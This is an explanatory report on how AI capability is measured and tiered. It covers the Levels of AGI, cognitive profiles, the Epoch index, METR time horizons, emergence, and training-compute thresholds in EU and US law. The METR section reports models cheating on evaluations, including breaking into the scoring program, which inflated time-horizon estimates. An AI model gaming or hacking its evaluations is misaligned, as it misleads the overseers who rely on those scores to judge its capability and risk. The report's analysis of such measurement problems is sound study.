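The system's level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most." It passes the 90th percentile on 70 of the 100 tasks and scores below the 50th on the other 30. It is therefore an Expert AGI (Level 3) if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging (Level 1) if the required share is above 70%. No choice of share makes it Competent (Level 2). A scheme that averaged the percentiles would give it 75.5 and call it Competent, although none of its individual scores is in the Competent range.

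Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a given level. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, which is much stricter than "most" suggests. Elsewhere they describe what would be an even stricter standard, saying that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

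A system's level also depends on which tasks testers include and how finely they divide them. Suppose they split each of the 30 weak tasks into three, so that "tax advice" becomes advice on income, property and inheritance tax, and the system does equally badly on each. It now passes 70 tasks out of 160, or 44%, and is only Emerging even under a simple majority rule. Testers could also make the original system an Expert under the 90% rule by adding 200 tasks that it does well, since it would then pass 270 out of 300. "Levels of AGI" calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so a system's level could change even if the system stayed the same.

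Suppose evaluators compare the system with all adults instead of skilled adults, and one adult in ten has the skill for each task. On its weak tasks, the system beats the 90% of adults who lack the skill and 30% of the skilled tenth, or 93% of all adults. On its strong tasks, it beats 99.5% of all adults.

| Required share of tasks | Original list, skilled adults | Weak tasks split in three, skilled adults | Original list, all adults |
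|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Expert | Emerging | Exceptional |
| At least 90% | Emerging | Emerging | Expert |

The system's abilities are the same in all six cells. A system at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on every task would be rated Expert whatever the task list or the required share of tasks, so those two choices matter mainly for systems that perform much better on some tasks than on others. "Levels of AGI" predicts that general systems will be uneven in this way.

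Other schemes make these choices differently. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a minimum score in every family of abilities and counts a system's worst result in each family, so the 30 weak tasks would lower this system's rating. It also reserves the label "AGI" for systems that keep improving themselves without help. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) shows that people can agree on the principles for a good definition and still draw the lines in different places. It starts from the same six principles that Morris and colleagues proposed, such as judging capabilities rather than inner processes, but has three levels instead of six. Its top level is for systems that can evolve without any human intervention.

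### Contested values and degrees of generality

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors object to the concept of AGI itself, arguing in 2024 and again in 2025 that it involves contested values even when researchers present it as a technical matter.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". A system might meet that definition by excelling at accountancy and sales, even if it were very bad at comforting a grieving friend. Morris and colleagues criticise the definition because economic value may not capture artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. They would choose tasks that people value in a broader sense. That seems like an improvement, but people who value different things would still choose different tasks, and a different list can move a system by two levels.

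Values affect which tasks are chosen, but they don't make the results subjective. Once people have agreed on the tasks and a comparison group, whether a system beats 90% of that group is a fact. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open partly because they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to help write it. That is a fair reason, but nobody can inspect the values in the list until someone writes it.

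Another difficulty is that generality comes in degrees, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argued in 2025, while the DeepMind scheme has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. AlphaGo plays one game and clearly belongs in the narrow column. A system that could do all the work of an insurance office and nothing else would be harder to place, because "Levels of AGI" defines "narrow" as a clearly scoped set of tasks and "general" as a wide range of them. As with the puzzle of the heap, there is no obvious number of tasks at which a system stops being narrow and becomes general.

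Instead of using columns, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in a hypothetical intelligence score, defined as an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks or some other very broad set. The score allows for any degree of generality. But calculating it requires a weight for each task, so someone still has to decide how much insurance work should count compared with Go.

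### From levels to profiles

In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind that included Morris and two of her original co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, set out a way to do the missing measurement. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describe the 2023 levels as a first step. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on psychology and neuroscience:

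- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight.

Testing has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a "cognitive profile".

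A profile keeps information that a level loses. If the system from the worked example had all its weak tasks in memory, attention and social cognition, its profile would show seven high results and three low ones, and a hospital looking for help with patient conversations would see that the system was unsuitable. But some information is still lost within each faculty. Suppose each of the ten faculties has ten tasks, three of them weak. If the evaluators averaged the percentiles, every faculty would score 75.5, and the profile would look flat and show none of the thirty weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues mention more sophisticated statistical methods for combining scores and ask evaluators to report the uncertainty around each result.

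The new framework doesn't assign levels, but it still includes cut points. It describes what it would mean for a system to score below the human median on at least one faculty, above the median on all ten, or at the 99th percentile on all ten. A system now has to do well on every faculty, whereas the 2023 scheme required only "most" tasks. The comparison group has also changed, from adults with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This can make the test much easier for specialised knowledge. For example, the framework counts legal knowledge as part of memory, and a system that knew less law than the average lawyer could still beat nearly everyone in such a sample.

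Burnell and colleagues have good reason to want a broad sample, since they are interested in the full range of human ability. But as a result, "99th percentile" describes a different achievement in the 2026 paper than in the 2023 paper, even though the papers come from the same company and share three authors.

Whether the faculties predict anything is still an open question. According to the paper, a system with poor planning would be expected to struggle with long tasks, for example, but researchers still need to demonstrate such links. If the links hold, a system's profile would support predictions about its performance on untested tasks. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. It describes existing benchmarks as insufficient, with large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and says that work with academics is under way to fill them.

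### Whether the levels helped with GPT-6 Astra

Even without good measurements, the levels might be useful as a convention, but only if people use them. Morris and colleagues argued for them largely on the grounds that a common language would help people compare models and discuss risks. Some of the details hardly matter for that purpose. A cutoff at the 85th percentile would have worked about as well as one at the 90th, and Morris and colleagues later renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" without changing its definition.

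A test came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would date the creation of AGI to about this time and said "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. He had already declared AGI achieved in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

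Huang gave no definition of AGI, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. He also thought Astra didn't meet conventional definitions, because its progress in areas such as programming didn't show general ability.

The levels could have made the argument over Astra clearer. ChatGPT was already an Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale in 2023, so it is more useful to ask which level Astra has reached than whether it is AGI at all. But Brockman, Huang and Marcus were arguing about a single threshold called AGI, which the levels were supposed to replace. Morris and colleagues thought that many of the older definitions they examined best matched Competent AGI (Level 2), while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Exceptional AGI (Level 4). If Brockman had the charter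 in mind, he was claiming something near Level 4, and a critic could reject that while accepting that Astra had reached Level 2.

Even if they had agreed to use the levels, they would not have known which one Astra had reached. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. None of these scores is a percentile of skilled adults. A score of 59.3% might be better than nine in ten office workers or only one in ten, depending on how well they do on the same test.

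ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, does compare systems with people. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the game levels. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said this does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Astra's score also fell from 99.9% to 62.7% under the standard setup, which doesn't let a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems with their built-in tools, and accept that the result then depends on the software around the model. Two assessors who ran Astra with different software could therefore give it different levels.

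To place Astra properly, someone would have to write a broad list of tasks, recruit skilled adults for each one and give them the same tools as the system. That would be slow and expensive. Arguing against a high level is much easier, since a critic only needs to find enough ordinary tasks that Astra does badly.

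## Continuous capability scales and whether they contain natural breaks

Placing Astra on DeepMind's scale would require a sample of skilled adults for every task. Comparing AI models with each other is much easier, because developers and testers have already published many benchmark scores, which statisticians can combine into one continuous scale. If such a scale measured a real property, regulators could divide it into tiers, as doctors set a threshold for fever. But nobody can check the scale by observing a model's capability directly, a problem the makers of early thermometers also had with temperature.

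### How scientists came to trust thermometers

A thermometer shows how far a fluid has expanded. To turn that into a temperature, its maker has to know how the fluid expands as it warms, and finding that out by experiment seems to require a thermometer that already works. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 °C in freezing water and 100 °C in boiling water, because their makers defined the scale by those points, but they disagreed in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26, according to NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

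In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a way to choose between thermometer liquids. If someone mixes equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, the result should be halfway between the two temperatures. On De Luc's scale, where water boiled at 80, halfway was 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. Checking who was right would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

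Henri Victor Regnault's experiments in the 1840s relied on much less theory. He tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he adopted air as his standard. The test is based on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which says that a real property can't have two different values in the same situation.

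Agreement is only a minimum requirement. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but not that they were correct. Chang also describes an earlier dispute about the heat of furnaces, which the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU, his critics' methods were as poorly established as his own, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement was still some evidence for them, because methods as different as timing how long an object took to cool and measuring the expansion of air could easily have disagreed.

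### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to comparing AI models over long periods. On a very hard mathematics test, two early models would both score zero even if one was much better than the other, and on an easy test all the newest models would get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains.

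The method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the slope, α, determines how quickly it climbs. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well, but it can't distinguish between models that are all far above or all far below its difficulty.

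Fitting the index takes three steps.

1. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This was about a fifth of the possible pairs, since few models had taken every test.
2. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. It used no information about when anyone had released a model or how much compute had gone into it.
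3. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and the size of the unit, because the data can't determine either. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving the slopes.

For the third step, the paper gave a common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the public index instead fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for every other model.

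The same page gives the numbers needed to predict a score. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.966, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 15.4 points below and should score about 4%. If Epoch had instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, the difficulty would be 77 and the slope 0.042, and GPT-5's expected score would still be 72%. The reference points are conventions, like the 0 and 100 of the Celsius scale.

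Models' scores on different benchmarks are fairly strongly correlated, and this is an empirical finding rather than a convention. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, only a little lower than the 0.79 for those in the same category. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with a separate measure, the length of task that a model can complete. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

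The estimated pace of progress at the frontier hardly changed when Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with some benchmarks left out at random. The median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 originally. They also checked whether developers' attention to famous benchmarks had inflated the estimates. Estimates of the models' capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers report than on those they don't, but random splits of the benchmarks produced differences that large about a fifth of the time.

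A regulator would still find the index awkward to use as a threshold. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value can shift when new data about other models are added, so a model could cross the threshold without anyone changing or retesting it. A highly specialised model may also get a low value despite being very capable in its field, so a threshold might miss a model that was excellent at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else.

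### What one factor explains

A single index makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. For five tests, that sum would capture about a fifth of the variation in a large sample if the scores were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

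In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. For human intelligence tests, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. But Krakauer's models came from different years, and newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about its own correlations.

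Krakauer therefore removed the trend over time from each benchmark and found that a model that did well for its release date on one test generally did well for its date on the others. One component still captured 77% of the variance, so the common factor doesn't only reflect progress over time.

Other analyses give lower figures. Krakauer cites work by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variation to the first component, using a wider set of tests that included games, images and operating a computer. Each percentage depends on which tests and models the researchers chose, so they are not competing estimates of one quantity. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with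 a 2023 analysis by Burnell and others that found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch's second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". This profile fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding.

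Krakauer looked for smaller groups of abilities by removing the main component and examining what was left. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the main component probably produces much of this negative correlation. It leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialisation.

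The paper's title refers to a possible decline of the general factor. On four benchmarks, one component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised. However, the later group contained four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

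### Why the scores move together

Even a very strong common factor would not show that models have one underlying ability. Suppose pupils at some schools do better in French, chemistry and swimming than pupils at other schools. The results for the three subjects would be highly correlated, and an analyst could summarise them in a single number. But the correlation might exist because rich schools hire good teachers for every subject, in which case extra chemistry lessons would not improve anyone's French.

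Epoch describes two similar possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Krakauer adds that models' scores could be correlated because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

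Language models trained only to predict the next word overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, which suggests that learning carries over between tasks. But Anthropic's work on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this weak evidence for the contingent world and thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence. It proposes testing models on something unusual that they haven't seen in training, but outsiders can't easily tell what would qualify because they don't know what was in the training data.

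In either world, the index could predict how current models will do on many new tests. But in the contingent world, its predictions would hold only while developers kept improving everything at once.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch's FAQ describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of these steps comes from the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% each worth one unit. A different curve would give different spacing. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other.

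A five-point gain also means different things on different tests. On ARC-AGI, it multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.9. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it multiplies them by only 1.5. The forum post discusses a remedy from educational testing, the Rasch model, which uses only tests with equal slopes. A given gain would then multiply the odds by the same factor on every test, which would make the intervals meaningful. But the intervals would measure skill at answering benchmark questions, and nobody knows how that skill translates into ability outside the tests.

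*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) calls for a general theory that would establish when numbers like these are justified. One of its foundations is the representational theory of measurement, which allows a numerical scale only if the relations between the things being measured match the relations between the numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, but models can't always be ordered this way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If one model is better at coding and another at images, neither is at least as capable as the other on both, so someone has to decide how much each skill counts or keep two scales. Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and doesn't offer a finished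 scale.

The difficulty with intervals is less serious for tiers, because a cut point only requires that models be ranked in order. If Epoch stretched the top half of its index, the number at the threshold might change, but the same models would be above it.

The gaps between models' scores can depend on the choice of scale, even when their ranking doesn't. For example, four models might score 10, 20, 50 and 60 on one scale, with a large gap in the middle, but 10, 20, 30 and 40 on an equally good one. Water's freezing point doesn't depend on the temperature scale in this way, because people can see ice without a thermometer. A convincing break in capability should likewise show up in what models do, whichever scale people use.

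### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability in units of human time. It has skilled people complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and α is the slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

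This is nearly the same formula as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but the result depends on the success rate that people choose. The table shows two invented models. Model A has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, and Model B has a 50% horizon of 50 minutes and a slope of 2.

| Required success rate | Model A | Model B |
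|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 5 minutes |

Model A has the longer time horizon at a 50% success rate, but Model B has the longer one at 80% and 99%. Even the order of the models depends on the success rate, so a tier based on time horizons could contain different models depending on which rate is used. Someone who will check every result might reasonably care about the 50% figure, while someone who plans to leave a system unsupervised would want a figure for a much higher success rate.

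The choice of measure also affects how fast progress appears. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives METR's 50% time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. In minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. At an 80% success rate, it was only about 40% as big as all earlier progress. If doublings are the natural unit, the upgrade was about 1.3 doublings at the 50% rate, which sounds much less dramatic.

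The post also reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed would lower its horizon by about a quarter, even though passing more tasks ought to raise it. This happens because the formula has only one slope, so the extra successes on short tasks make the curve steeper and it falls to 50% sooner. The horizon also depends on whose times METR uses. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to provide comparison times. If a whole set of tasks showed the same difference, using the engineers' times would turn a ten-hour horizon into a one-hour horizon.

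The biggest discrepancy came from how METR scored cheating. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. Counting cheating runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. A regulator with a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have to choose a scoring rule before it could decide whether the model exceeded it. METR did not regard its June figures as robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

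Different rules make sense for different purposes. A model that breaks into the scoring program hasn't shown that it can do the assigned work, so an employer might count the attempt as a failure. A security team might be more worried by the break-in than by anything the task was meant to test. The three figures measure different things about the model, and calling all of them its "time horizon" hides this.

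### Whether the score belongs to the model

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar problem because they came from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

By the principle of single value, these can't both be measurements of one property of the model. They make sense as measurements of two systems, each consisting of Astra and a harness. Regnault's mercury thermometers similarly disagreed partly because of their glass, which nobody had meant to measure.

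Which system to classify depends on the purpose. A buyer comparing models from several companies might prefer the standard harness, whose result ARC Prize uses for such comparisons. A company assessing a product should test the harness that customers will get. If the danger is that someone might steal the model, the relevant system is the best one a thief could build. A low score with a poor harness, like one with careless prompts, would not support a rule-out argument. Better harnesses may also appear after a developer has assigned a tier, so the risk could rise even if the model stayed the same.

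The whole capability index has this problem. Many of its scores come from outside testers, and Ho and colleagues note that these testers generally don't use the same software for every model. The index gives each model a single number, but that number is partly an average over different combinations of model and software.

### The search for jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that larger language models had some abilities that small ones lacked, and that the small models' results did not predict the change. They called these abilities emergent. In arithmetic, for example, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Such a rise would be an obvious place to begin a tier.

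Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most of the digits right scores zero. When the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked gradual.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result.

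| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

While success on single steps improved steadily, the share of tasks completed would stay near zero until each step was about 80% reliable, and then rise rapidly.

An all-or-nothing score may be the right one for safety purposes, even though "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) is sometimes taken to show that the jumps in such scores aren't real. An attacker who needs ten steps to succeed gains little if only nine do. The range where the score rises steeply would then be a sensible place for a threshold, though it wouldn't supply an exact line. That range also depends on the task. A model that is 90% reliable at each step would finish a twenty-step task only about 12% of the time. If the user can notice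 a mistake and try again, the rise begins earlier and is less steep.

A break in general capability would instead appear as clusters of models on the index with a wide gap between them. The paper by Ho and colleagues lists estimates for seventeen well-known models of the 179 in its data, from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5. The biggest gap between neighbours in this selection, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-4, is 0.20, or between four and five months of progress at the frontier's average rate of 0.55 units a year. Even a wider gap would not prove much, because it could come from the release schedule. A company that built a series of slightly better models but released only the last one would leave a gap.

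Ho and colleagues found a change in the speed of progress. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the factor of two they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

They find some support in METR's time horizons, which also seemed to grow faster from 2024, doubling about every four months instead of every seven. The forum post on the missing y-axis suggests that both measures might share a fault. If the newer tests separated models more sharply, steady progress could look like an acceleration on both scales. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models, and their slopes were about 1.5 times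 as steep on average. In METR's tests, progress sped up at roughly the point where models had mastered a set of very short tasks and moved on to a set of longer ones.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. As the post's theory would predict, WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, but one benchmark isn't enough to settle the question. Reasoning models may instead really have improved faster, leading testers to write harder reasoning tests. In either case, faster improvement would not create a boundary between kinds of model, because capability would still pass through every level in between.

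## Training compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers avoided most of these measurement problems by basing their thresholds on training compute, which developers can count without testing the model. It is unclear whether training compute tracks the harm lawmakers worry about from highly capable models.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of that article of the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the "systemic risk" tier. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", defined in the Act as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute serves only as evidence for the first, since the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point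 operations (FLOP). The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins because companies plan large runs in advance. With the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception. For example, if a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out no better than those of two years earlier, it could submit benchmark results showing how far the model is behind the leading models. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers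 the case.

The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the model would still pose risks that need ongoing management. The European tier therefore refers only to the model, while Anthropic uses the "ASL-3" label for both a model and its protections.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Some of these factors have little to do with ability. For example, a mediocre model that half of Europe's banks relied on could do widespread damage by failing, and its training compute would not indicate that risk.

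Recital 111 describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that is expected to change. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and has said it could also add other thresholds. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

The guidelines use another compute threshold, 10^23 operations, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft had proposed 10^22. The European Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic and non-profit groups, which it didn't think the Act should cover. The threshold rose tenfold because of a decision about whom to regulate, without any new finding about what models can do.

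The 10^23 threshold is itself a rough proxy for a model with about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Among the Commission's eight examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 0.6 billion is above it at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Under the guidelines, a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and one above it may not. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train isn't general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it does well.

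### Counting the operations

For a typical language model, a simple formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

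6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

These are roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation. All of these estimates are well above the EU's threshold and well below 10^26.

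An auditor can check the answer against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second each. At 40% of their peak, they would take about 64 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so an auditor would have reason to question a company that claimed to have finished in a week. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

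The EU asks only that estimates be accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. That error is small compared with the growth of the largest training runs, which have been growing by a factor of four or five a year. At that rate, 30% amounts to two or three months of growth.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. If a developer has one model write 100 practice examples and trains another on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to write all 100, or none of it if the examples are publicly accessible. If a developer builds a model by combining ten others that each took 10^25 operations, the Commission's rule adds them up to 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest, which gives 10^25, just short of triggering the presumption.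 Two auditors with the same records will therefore agree only if they follow the same accounting rules, which are partly conventional too.

### The American lines

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, attribute the difference to the models each threshold was meant to cover. The most advanced models in 2024 had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU threshold covered several existing models, while the American one probably covered none and would apply to the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the same threshold.

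California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

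| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Status | In force | Revoked in 2025 | Enacted in 2025 |
| Other test | Commission can designate models below the line | None for general-purpose models | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Notify the government, share safety test results, report on security | Publish information about models, report incidents |
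| Who reviews the line | The Commission | The Secretary of Commerce | A state department, which advises the legislature |

The revenue test does not depend on any property of the model. If a company with $400 million in revenue and one with $600 million trained identical models, only the larger company would have the fuller duties. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

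The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million, so its financial test was based on the cost of the model rather than the size of the company. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

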